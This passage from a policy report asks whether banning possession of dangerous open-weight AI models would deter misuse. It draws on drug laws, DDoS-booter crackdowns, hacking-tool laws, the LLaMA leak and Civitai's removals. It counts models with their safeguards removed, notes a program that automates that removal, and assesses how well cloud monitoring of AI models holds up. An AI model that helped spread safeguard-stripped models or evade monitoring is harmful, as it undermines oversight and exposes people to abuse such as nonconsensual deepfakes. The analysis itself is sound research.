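Other studies find no effect. *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA* (2026) finds that the trend in Oregon's opioid deaths changed in December 2019, more than a year before decriminalisation, and that Oregon did not differ significantly from its neighbours. Scientific American points out that Washington's deaths kept accelerating after the state made possession a crime again in July 2021. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the new law told police to refer people to services for their first two offences. Axios' *Overdose deaths are falling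 in the U.S., but not in Oregon* (2024) reports that in the year to April 2024, deaths rose 22% in Oregon, 18% in Nevada and 42% in Alaska. Neither Nevada nor Alaska had decriminalised possession.

Hall and colleagues have data covering the longest period and a sound objection to how earlier research measured fentanyl, so decriminalisation may well have caused some deaths. The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers adjust for fentanyl, which arrived at almost the same time as decriminalisation. Events since Oregon restored the penalties don't settle the question either. Jefferson Public Radio's *One year in, Oregon’s efforts to curb drug use* (2025) reports that possession arrests rose sharply and overdose deaths appeared to be falling, but deaths had already started falling in most of the country.

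Even firm evidence about deaths would be a poor measure of how many people the law deters, since a stronger drug can kill more people without anyone new taking it up. One of the few direct clues is a survey of 468 drug users in eight Oregon counties, cited in Reason's *Oregon Legislators Overwhelmingly Vote To Recriminalize Low-Level Drug Possession*. Only 1.5% had started using drugs since Measure 110 took effect. Such surveys tend to reach established users, so they could miss many people who only experimented.

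### Why a ban would not make copies expensive

Laws against supplying drugs raise prices because somebody has to make, smuggle and sell each dose, and everyone involved wants payment for the risk. Suppose a dealer sells 2,000 doses a year and wants an extra $50,000 a year to risk prison. Each dose then costs $25 more than it would if the trade were legal, and a customer who buys one a week pays an extra $1,300 a year.

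Someone who demanded the same $50,000 for distributing a banned model and sold 100,000 copies would need to add only 50 cents to the price of each. The buyer would pay this once and could then use the model thousands of times. Many people would also share the file for free, as they did with music and encryption software. Seizing one copy of a model would not reduce the supply as seizing a bootlegger's stock did, because people could still share the other copies.

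Fentanyl is so strong that a small parcel holds an enormous number of doses, so the smuggler's risk per dose is low. Brookings (2024) explains that police pursue suppliers in the hope that higher fentanyl prices will eventually reduce use, but suggests that forces in badly affected areas consider moving some of that effort to other work, such as breaking up open-air drug markets. If enforcement struggles to make fentanyl expensive, it has almost no chance of making a model file expensive.

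The largest models are a partial exception. An underground service that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro for paying customers would need costly machines and electricity, and investigators might trace its payments. Like a bootlegger, it would have to charge more to cover those risks. Training a new model is also expensive and hard to hide, so a ban could restrict future supply if it could be enforced against the developers, most of whom are in China.

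Buyers of illegal alcohol risked poison, and people who download banned models from strangers would risk getting files that someone had tampered with. That might deter some of them. But unlike drinkers, who couldn't test a bottle at home, users can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published to check that the copy is genuine. This doesn't work for altered versions, such as those with the safeguards removed, because their fingerprints no longer match the developer's.

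### Casual users, norms and open trade

Prohibition closed the legal alcohol trade almost completely, and a ban on models could do something similar. Large hosting platforms would delete the files, software companies would remove the models from their products, and most employers would forbid them. After 1920, a person who used to have a beer in the saloon on the way home had to look for a speakeasy. A ban on models would likewise end convenient access for the many people who use an open-weight model only because it comes with an app or a colleague set it up, and they would probably switch to a legal model without much thought. A ban on supply would have these effects whether or not possession was a crime.

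A ban on open-weight models would have less public support than Prohibition had in 1920. By then Americans had heard a century of campaigning against alcohol, and voters in many states had already chosen to ban it. Even with that support, drinking recovered within a few years. No comparable movement disapproves of people who run AI models at home, and most developers use open ones. A law could create some disapproval, particularly after a disaster that people blamed on an open model, but supporters of a ban can't count on that.

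The evidence from drug laws probably understates how many model users a possession offence would deter. People who depend on heroin will run risks that a software developer with a career to protect would not, and a permitted model can replace a banned one far better than anything sold legally can replace heroin. But the developer would be much harder to catch, because people who run a model on their own computer never have to take it outside. Police find drugs largely because people carry, buy and use them in public. When British Columbia's government brought the penalties back, it left possession at home legal because it was much more concerned about public use than private use.

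## Police action against buyers and sellers of denial-of-service attacks

People who buy denial-of-service attacks commit the crime at home on their own computers, as users of a banned AI model would, but they buy the attacks through websites that police can find and close. Seizing those websites has cut attacks by a fifth to two-fifths, for ten weeks at most. Cheap warning advertisements may have stopped the growth of attacks on Britain for more than half a year, although a later test in six other countries did not confirm that such advertisements work. Laws against obtaining hacking tools more closely resemble a ban on possessing models, and they have led to few prosecutions.

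### Who buys attacks

Websites known as booters sell attacks that knock a website or a home internet connection offline, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Customers need little skill beyond typing in a target. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions gamers who knock opponents out of a match and teenagers who disrupt online exams. Police believe most customers are minors. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) calls booters an attractive entry-level crime and warns that users can go on to more serious offences.

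Many customers wrongly think that buying an attack is legal, or that nobody enforces the law. They also take few precautions. After police seized the main booters' web addresses in December 2022, only about 2% of visits to those addresses came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's location.

Some of the people who might misuse an open-weight model are probably much like booter customers. They are young, curious about hacking, working alone at home, and unsure what the law forbids. If the threat of punishment deters anyone tempted by a dangerous model, it should deter them. But booter customers are a poor guide to how spies or professional criminals would react.

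A customer's chance of being caught has been low. In December 2016, police in 13 countries jointly targeted buyers, arresting 34 people and interviewing and cautioning 101 (*Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). One booter alone, vDOS, had tens of thousands of users. If all booters together had 50,000 customers, a low guess, the operation reached at most one in 370. Most customers identified by British police got a warning, while some sellers went to prison. A 19-year-old who ran Titaniumstresser, which customers reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, got 21 months after an appeal.

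### Sentences, seizures and search advertisements

Collier and colleagues counted attacks with decoy computers that booters unwittingly used, and checked the results against the totals that booters advertise. They used the trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods with significantly fewer. They found five between June 2016 and April 2019, each close to a well-publicised event. The table also includes the NCA's advertising campaign, which they assessed separately.

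| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a teenager over vDOS, December 2017 | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| NCA advertisements, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stops in the UK | 7–8 months |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
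| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three sellers, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, although the two sentencings in this table look effective. They had searched for falls first and then matched them to events. The sentencing of the people behind Titaniumstresser and another service, LizardStresser, did not coincide with a fall. The falls also varied oddly by country. After the vDOS sentencing, attacks on British targets fell by 20% and attacks on American ones barely changed, as one would expect if the news had frightened British users. But attacks on Russian targets fell by 37%, and few Russians are likely to have followed a British teenager's court case.

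Closing many sellers at once worked better than closing one, as with the British blocks on piracy sites. The December 2018 operation removed two of the three biggest booters, while the Webstresser seizure left customers plenty of alternatives. Closing the HackForums section had the longest effect of the five, probably because customers used it to find and compare booters. The joint operation against buyers in December 2016 fell within the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its section, so nobody can tell whether those arrests deterred anyone.

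*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the December 2018 seizures using records from large internet networks. It also found only a temporary reduction in attacks, and one booter quickly reopened at a new address.

The NCA's campaign was far cheaper than any of these operations. The agency paid Google to show a warning to people in the UK who searched for booters, and Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds. During 2017, attacks on the UK had been growing about 60% as fast as attacks on the United States. While the advertisements ran, attacks on the UK stopped growing and attacks on the United States grew faster. Attacks on the UK stayed level until August, about two months after the campaign ended, and then jumped.

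Collier and colleagues think the warning advertisements kept newcomers out but had little effect on existing customers. They think the advertisements worked by undermining a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and they doubt that fear of punishment explains the result. Similar advertisements could help a government that had just banned a model, because many people searching for it wouldn't know about the ban. Once most of them did know, the advertisements' effect would depend more on whether people expected to be caught.

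### The same advertisements in six more countries

The British result comes from one country, and the campaign there began in the same month as the vDOS sentence. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) tested such campaigns more thoroughly in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. Police ran seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Portugal in 2021 and 2022. Moneva and Leukfeldt compared attacks on those countries with attacks on six others that had no campaign, including Germany and France. The effects were mixed, and they concluded that the advertisements were not clearly effective in the short term.

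This test could have missed a modest effect. The data record the victim's country, while the advertisements targeted attackers in the countries where they ran. In the records of one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands. If the warnings had stopped a fifth of Dutch attackers, attacks on the Netherlands would have fallen by about a tenth. The last round of advertisements also covered hacking in general, and Google cut the Norwegian campaign short for allegedly breaking its advertising rules. The comparison is still stronger than the British one, and it makes a large effect from advertisements alone look doubtful.

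The NCA's advertisements also reached few people. Google showed them about 12,700 times in January 2018, and users clicked 517 times. Those numbers seem small for halting the growth of attacks on a whole country, though the advertisements could have mattered if they deterred a few newcomers who would each have ordered hundreds of attacks.

The wording of messages may matter. In a Dutch trial by Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, messages about what friends would think drew more engagement than messages about the law, but clicking on an advertisement doesn't show that someone has given up attacks. Moneva and Leukfeldt also review experiments that showed warning banners to intruders who broke into decoy computers. The banners didn't reduce the number of break-ins but seemed to shorten them. The warnings about child abuse images produced clearer results, perhaps because people saw them before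 reaching what they were looking for.

### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

In December 2022 the FBI, the NCA and Dutch police launched the largest operation yet against booters. The FBI seized the web addresses of 48 services, about half of those then working, and prosecutors charged six people in the United States. A second round followed in May 2023. Vu and colleagues tracked the results using four separate sets of attack records and visits to the seized addresses.

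| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Visits to the new addresses | 80–90% below the old level | Very few |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks | No clear change |

The sites came back quickly because their owners only had to buy a new web address, often nearly identical to the old one, and announce it on the messaging app Telegram. Most customers didn't follow them. Attacks recovered anyway, partly because two booters that accounted for more than half of all advertised attacks survived both rounds, and partly because new ones opened. Police may not have caused all of the six-week reduction, since attacks often fall around Christmas.

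The second round suggests that the same action can work less well when repeated. Some owners had already given up after December, and the rest had learned how to recover.

The NCA also set up fake booters to catch people looking for a replacement. Anyone who registered saw a warning, and officers visited a few of them at home. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December, but interest faded after about a week. The NCA wanted customers to distrust every booter, and there are some signs that this worked. Five years earlier, people on HackForums had mostly thought the British police lacked the skill to catch anyone. After the operation, Vu and colleagues found more posts expressing fear of arrest and fewer claiming that booters were legal. There were few such posts, though, and talking about fear doesn't prove that people stopped.

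*Taking Down Booters* (2025), on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, would count it as a success even if booters only went from being casual tools for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals. A ban on AI models might meet the same standard, but the committed criminals who kept using them would also be the most dangerous users.

### Seventy-five thousand warnings in 2026

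In April 2026, 21 countries took part in another operation. Paganini (2026) reports in *Operation PowerOFF* that police closed 53 web addresses, arrested four people and obtained databases with more than three million booter accounts. They sent more than 75,000 warnings by email and letter, about one for every 40 accounts. Many people probably had several accounts, so the share of users who got a warning may have been higher. Police also placed warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay in cryptocurrency.

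A personal warning shows a customer that police already know who they are, which makes it more like the notices that got people in New Jersey to pay their court debts than like a general advertisement. Dutch police had tried this in 2021, when they wrote to 29 customers of a closed booter. The Record's *Dutch police send warning letters to customers of DDoS booter service* quotes the letter, in which police called it a final warning and mentioned a criminal record and the loss of the recipient's computer. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of either set of letters.

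American authorities had seized more than 100 web addresses and charged more than 11 people over four years, but booter services had continued to proliferate, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026). In September 2026 the authorities seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost an address in 2022 and, by one estimate, had more than 550,000 users, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. That month Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported that police action had had some effect on the number of attacks but that the attacks were becoming more intense. One possible explanation is that the market is losing casual customers and keeping serious ones.

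### Why a downloaded model is harder to police

When police close a booter, every customer loses the service at once, including those who never hear about the closure, but people who have already downloaded a banned model keep it when a download site closes. Seizing such sites would therefore probably reduce misuse for less than six weeks, unless police acted before many people had copies.

Booters also keep accounts and take payments, whereas someone who copies a free model from a friend leaves no account or payment record. Police found the 75,000 people they warned because the sellers had stored their details. When PayPal shut booters' accounts, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

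The methods police use against booters would also be suitable against an underground service that ran a large banned model for paying customers. Police could also set up fake download pages, because people usually search for a model online even if they later run it offline.

Daniel Thomas, who worked on the 2019 research, says in the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved* that "even people running booter services think that booting is lame". He thinks this attitude makes the market easier to disrupt. By contrast, few people who run open-weight models are embarrassed about it, and many regard it as a skill worth showing off.

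Fear of arrest can also help spread a dangerous program. In September 2016 the author of Mirai, which took over other people's devices to launch huge attacks, published its source code on HackForums. According to Collier and colleagues, the author apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Once anyone could download the code, having it proved little. Three weeks later, attackers using Mirai caused outages at Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. Someone who secretly held a stolen or banned model would have the same reason to publish it.

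### British and German laws on hacking tools

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to programs that a person can keep, so it resembles a ban on models more than the action against booters does. Since 2008 it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool intending that someone will use it for a computer crime. Since 2015 it has also clearly been a crime to obtain a tool to commit such a crime oneself. The maximum sentence is two years. Having the tool is not in itself an offence. Downloading a password-cracking program is a crime if the person intends to break into accounts with it, but not if they are checking their employer's security.

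A broader clause in the section covers anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely" to be used in a computer crime. A researcher who publishes a useful tool, or a developer who publishes a strong open-weight model, can be fairly sure that some criminal will eventually try it. Official guidance therefore tells prosecutors to consider whether the maker designed the tool mainly for crime, whether sellers offer it through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it for lawful work.

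Prosecutions are rare. The law firm RPC counted 47 under the Computer Misuse Act in 2017, only some of them under section 3A. Prosecutors tend to use section 3A alongside other charges. The operator of Titaniumstresser, for example, admitted supplying a tool for computer crime, carrying out attacks and laundering the proceeds.

Under section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since August 2007, the program's purpose matters as well as the person's. The section punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing passwords, or programs whose purpose is to commit those crimes. The maximum sentence was one year in prison until 2015 and is now two years.

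Germany's security industry feared that the law would cover ordinary testing tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints from a security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user, because it thought none of them risked prosecution. It explained that the law covers a program only if someone developed or altered it in order to commit crimes, and that this purpose must be visible from the outside. A program isn't covered just because criminals could use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be legal under this test and under a law modelled on the British ban on AI models made to produce abuse images.

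### The arrests of Blackshades buyers

In May 2014 police in more than a dozen countries arrested 97 people for making, selling or using Blackshades, a program that let its user secretly control another person's computer, read their files and switch on their webcam. It cost as little as $40 and had infected more than half a million computers. Police traced buyers through the sellers' own records. American authorities said there were several thousand customers. If there were 5,000, about 2% of them were arrested, or slightly fewer because some of the 97 were sellers.

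American prosecutors charged buyers of Blackshades with breaking into computers, rather than relying on possession alone. One buyer received two years in prison, and the software's Swedish co-creator received almost five.

The arrests were reported worldwide, but they didn't end demand for such programs. In 2019 police shut down a similar product, Imminent Monitor, which had about 14,500 buyers. They arrested 13 of its heaviest users, or about one buyer in 1,100. Europol said the shutdown also stopped existing copies from working, because the program depended on the seller's licensing system. A downloaded model has no licensing system that police could switch off.

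### Did these laws deter honest researchers?

Section 202c deterred some lawful work almost immediately. Before it took effect, the German developer of KisMAC, a tool for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it, and volunteers elsewhere took over. The security researcher Stefan Esser removed code that demonstrated flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The hacker group Phenoelit took its German site offline. None of them had been charged under the new law.

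Others tested whether they risked prosecution. The technology magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which had pointed users to a password-cracking program. Prosecutors declined to act. The editor of the magazine *iX* reported himself to the police for distributing security tools on a disc, and prosecutors dropped that case too. These decisions and the 2009 ruling probably calmed most professionals. There is no well-known case of a German court convicting a security researcher simply for having a tool.

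Researchers still have reason to fear other computer-crime laws. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password found in a company's software to look at its database, which exposed the details of hundreds of thousands of shoppers. In Britain, 80% of respondents to a 2020 survey by the trade body techUK and the CyberUp Campaign worried about breaking the Computer Misuse Act while investigating threats. People who share the campaign's aim of changing the Act were probably more likely to respond. Respondents' main concern was the ban on unauthorised access, so the survey is weak evidence of how much section 3A by itself worries them.

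The German reaction is the most useful evidence for the debate about AI models, because developers and researchers withdrew lawful tools before anyone had been prosecuted. A possession offence for named models would probably deter more of them, since it would remove the requirement of criminal intent or purpose that protects them under existing laws. A company like Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in, might obtain an official exemption. An independent researcher without a lawyer or an employer would find that much harder and might delete the model instead.

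## What happened when model weights were leaked or taken down

Developers and platforms have taken down model files several times, but copies have survived in all the best-known cases. The takedowns made some models harder to find, which probably put off some casual users, but nobody has measured how many people stopped using them. There is no well-known case of anyone being sued or criminally charged just for downloading a model. These cases therefore show what removing files can achieve, but they provide almost no evidence about whether fear of punishment deters people.

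### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link spread quickly and several torrents soon offered the model, CyberScoop reported. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own LLaMA page.

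The four LLaMA models have 118 billion weights between them, or about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which takes roughly half an hour to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including a notice that reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 17 days after the leak (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to a page that helped people download LLaMA and to 402 related copies of that page. In those 17 days, one person with a one-gigabit connection could have sent out nearly 800 copies of all four models.

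The notice had no effect on the torrents. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that users had also put the model on Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned people against uploading the weights.

Meta asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder, but it isn't known to have sued anyone for downloading the model. It could have traced people through BitTorrent, much as record companies traced music sharers on Kazaa. It probably had little wish to, since it defended its way of releasing models even after the leak, and in July 2023 it published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leak shows how little takedown requests achieve once copies are circulating. People might have behaved differently if they had expected Meta or the police to pursue them.

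### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website for sharing image models, many of them small add-ons that make a general model, such as Stable Diffusion, draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Of about 2,100 models of real people examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women, and many seemed intended for making sexual images without the women's consent.

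Only 2,804 people had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975, so banning the most active uploaders could have slowed the supply. But making a new model took as few as 20 photographs, a good graphics card and about 15 minutes, so other people could replace the deleted ones fairly easily.

In May 2025 Civitai lost its ability to take card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai cited pressure from payment companies and new laws. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, a plausible number given the earlier count of almost 2,400 added a month by December 2024. Payment companies thus helped cause the removal without anyone having to arrest or sue a user.

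Many of the models that Civitai deleted survived because users organised on the chat service Discord to save them first. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 copies to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the deleted models. The true share could be much higher, because the reporter could trace only copies that those users had listed.

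The copies had names like "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. Users needed a separate website that matched each deleted model to its copies. Transformer, which published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, sent Hugging Face the addresses of some of these models in July 2025. The company removed some of them but did not ban the main uploaders.

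Many Civitai users had moved to a rival, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted sexual and celebrity models because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Closing a second popular source probably inconvenienced people more than closing the first, as with the British blocks on piracy sites, though no one seems to have measured the effect.

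### What survived a year later

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) catalogued 23,947 image models made for purposes that hosting platforms prohibit or restrict, using data up to May 2026. Three-quarters were for sexual images, and more than a third copied other people's characters. Only 935 depicted real people, the problem Civitai's ban addressed.

One archive site listed 8,318 of these models, including 997 that were no longer on Civitai. Nearly half of the models in the catalogue dated April 2025 appeared on the archive on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. People seem to have been making backup copies while continuing to use Civitai, although one month is too short to be sure.

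*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a 4chan board where people exchange fake sexual images of real people. Almost all of the sexual models that users shared there came through one archive, and most of those had disappeared from their original platform at least once.

| Source | Models examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, July 2025 | At least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted | More than 5,000, or about 10%, found on Hugging Face |
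| Wang and colleagues, to May 2026 | 8,318 restricted models on an archive site | 997, or 12%, no longer on Civitai |
| Cui and colleagues, early 2026 | 1,451 sexual models shared through 4chan | 98.7% came through one archive; 63% of those had been deleted elsewhere at least once |

Only the 404 Media figure estimates how many deleted models survived. The other two studies started with models people could still find, so they can't show how many had disappeared. The people sharing links on 4chan are also unusually committed, and casually curious people may never have heard of the archive.

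By 2026, deleting models trained to depict particular people would have prevented only some of the abuse. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the fake images and videos on the board depicted non-celebrities. A user can now make such an image from a single photograph with a general-purpose image or video model, without an add-on trained on the victim.

Some tools for doing this were also easy to find. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools that people could run on Hugging Face's website. Seven undressed a woman in a test picture, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics then set up a tool that recorded requests without producing images, and 73% of the 1,081 requests it received within a week were sexual. People who want these images therefore don't necessarily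 need a hidden archive.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its publisher withdrew it

In December 2023, Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that a huge public list of web images used to train Stable Diffusion included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. He recommended that platforms stop distributing, where feasible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024, Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from its Hugging Face page without giving a reason.

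After Runway withdrew the model, another account on Hugging Face soon offered it, so it remained easy to get. Around January 2025, version 1.5 was getting more than three million downloads a month on the site, according to Hawkins and colleagues. That figure includes automated downloads and doesn't show whether use had fallen since the withdrawal.

Runway's decision was a weak restriction because the model's licence let people redistribute it and Hugging Face chose to keep hosting it. A government order to remove the model from every large platform would have had more effect on casual users, but by itself it would not have affected existing copies or the many models that others had built from version 1.5. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were the basis for 4,812 of the models in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

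### How many models have had their safeguards removed

Language models that no longer refuse harmful requests are also common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It also found 8,164 copies that other users had compressed and repackaged for ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 per original.

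The supply of models with their safeguards removed grew much faster after a free program automated the process in November 2025. People had been publishing about 89 originals a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Most had published only one, so finding and stopping them individually would take a lot of work for each model taken down.

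An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found more such models, identifying 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. It used software that could recognise models whose names did not advertise the lack of safeguards, while 10a Labs relied mostly on keyword searches. 10a Labs also used an AI model to classify the search results, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Both counts include many near-duplicates. The true number is unclear, but it is certainly in the thousands.

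10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could also serve lawful purposes, including adult fiction, security testing and ordinary conversation, so people who use these models aren't necessarily using them for crime.

### Most people use a few sources

*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models, which together were downloaded from Hugging Face more than three billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. The average was two million downloads each, although the most popular models had far more.

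Downloads of models without safeguards are also concentrated in a small share of the models. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but only 8% of the models had more than 10,000. Even if every other model had reached 10,000, that 8% would account for about 40% of all downloads, and its real share was probably much larger.

Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, so removing them would take down about half of the copies that are easiest to run at home. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Its models persist as copies elsewhere, according to 10a Labs, which gives no figures for how many people downloaded them before and after the account disappeared. Another account mainly converts ordinary models, so removing it would also inconvenience many people with no interest in avoiding safeguards.

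Convenience matters to developers. Of the programs 10a Labs found, 43% referred to a registry that lets users install a model with one command, and only 14% referred to direct downloads from Hugging Face. Almost a third relied on a single family of models, largely because that registry offered it. The number of new programs also began rising months before the supply of models did, at about the time the registry became easier to use. If the registry dropped those models, some developers would look for another source, but others would probably choose from what the registry still offered.

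Platforms can keep some kinds of model scarce if they check uploads. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse images, which Britain has since voted to make illegal to possess. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of children, though it then hosted tens of thousands of models of adult celebrities. Wang and colleagues later put 1,105 models across eight platforms in a category for sexual depictions of minors, which also covered non-realistic images. Screening seems to have worked best where a platform had a clear rule and enforced it.

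### Licence terms and the people who break them

A developer can attach conditions to published weights, but most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21% came with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden purposes such as fraud or weapons development. About 61% had standard open-source licences, which generally allow any use.

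The policies that do exist are hard to enforce. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking users to agree. Copyright may not help, because US law protects only works with a human author and no court has settled whether weights qualify. Meta's notice to GitHub relied on copyright, so a downloader might have had a defence. Chae and colleagues add that developers often have no practical way to detect violations.

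Platforms occasionally enforce a developer's terms. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing, saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it. 404 Media found that Hugging Face still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. The penalty in such cases is the loss of the upload. There is no well-known case of a developer suing a private individual for using an open-weight model in a forbidden way, so a person who ignores these terms at home currently faces almost no risk.

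### Does restriction move use out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to open models, without offering a supervised alternative, moves people to places where the authorities see less. If so, a ban could leave the police knowing less about dangerous uses than before. The paper offers four main pieces of evidence:

- Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade controls on hardware, which they need for training new models as well as running existing ones.
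- Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. They accumulated on an open website, mostly without any restriction that could have displaced them.
- Free programs have made it easy to run models at home. The growth of these programs doesn't show that a ban drove anyone to them.
- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools.

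The Gartner survey is the most relevant to the claim because it concerns people breaking a ban. But it counts organisations, and one disobedient employee is enough for an organisation to be included. If 200 employees used a chatbot before a ban and ten used it secretly afterwards, the organisation would still be among the 69%. The survey also gives no figure for use before the employers' bans, and it covers public AI tools in general, many of which run on their makers' computers. None of the four indicators compares the use of open weights before and after a restriction.

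Civitai is a better test and partly supports the argument. After the ban, some models of real people ended up on Hugging Face under meaningless names, which would have made them harder for moderators and victims to find. Cui and colleagues also saw links from 4chan to private groups on Discord and Telegram, but had no earlier data to show that removals had caused the move. Some users may not follow when files move, however. When American and British police seized the booters' web addresses, most of the sites returned within days but lost most of their visitors.

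A ban can also drive some use into hiding while reducing total use. Suppose 1,000 people download a model from a large platform, and after a ban 700 give up while 300 find a hidden copy. Hidden downloads rise from zero to 300, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* would predict, but total downloads fall by 70%. The effect on safety would depend on who those 300 people are.

The paper accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says only that displacement may offset the gain. For models that people run at home, a ban would also reduce visibility less than the argument implies, because it would hide downloads but home use is already hidden.

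## An estimate of how much misuse a possession ban would prevent

A ban on possessing a dangerous open-weight model might prevent a fair share of the harm if casual users caused most of it, but very little if a few determined people did. In both cases, most of the benefit would probably come from removing the model from platforms and companies, which a government can do without making possession a crime. Nobody has measured these effects, so the estimates below use assumed numbers to show what the answer depends on.

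### How police could find a banned model

Download records from hosting platforms are the cheapest source. They can show which account or internet address took a file and when, but not whether the person kept it or ran it. They miss anyone who got the model from a friend, a torrent or an uncooperative foreign site. They would also give police a list made up almost entirely of people who mean no harm. Suppose one in 10,000 of the people behind GLM-5.3's 410,000 early downloads was planning a serious crime, and police had a screening method that flagged 99% of the planners and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 41 planners and 4,100 other people.

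No method exists for estimating how much misuse a possession ban would prevent. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, discusses a similar problem with violent material online in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025). He writes that only a tiny fraction of the young people who view such material go on to commit violence, and that no algorithm can tell an attacker from a fantasist.

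Cloud companies know who rents a machine and roughly how heavily it is used. Some already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes as a similar practice. But to identify a particular model, a company might have to inspect its customers' files or requests, which can include medical records and trade secrets. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI models running on large commercial services. Ansari rated 13 as adequate against users with few resources, three against users with the resources of a state, and none against a state running the model on its own machines. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't cover home computers, where most of the methods can't be applied.

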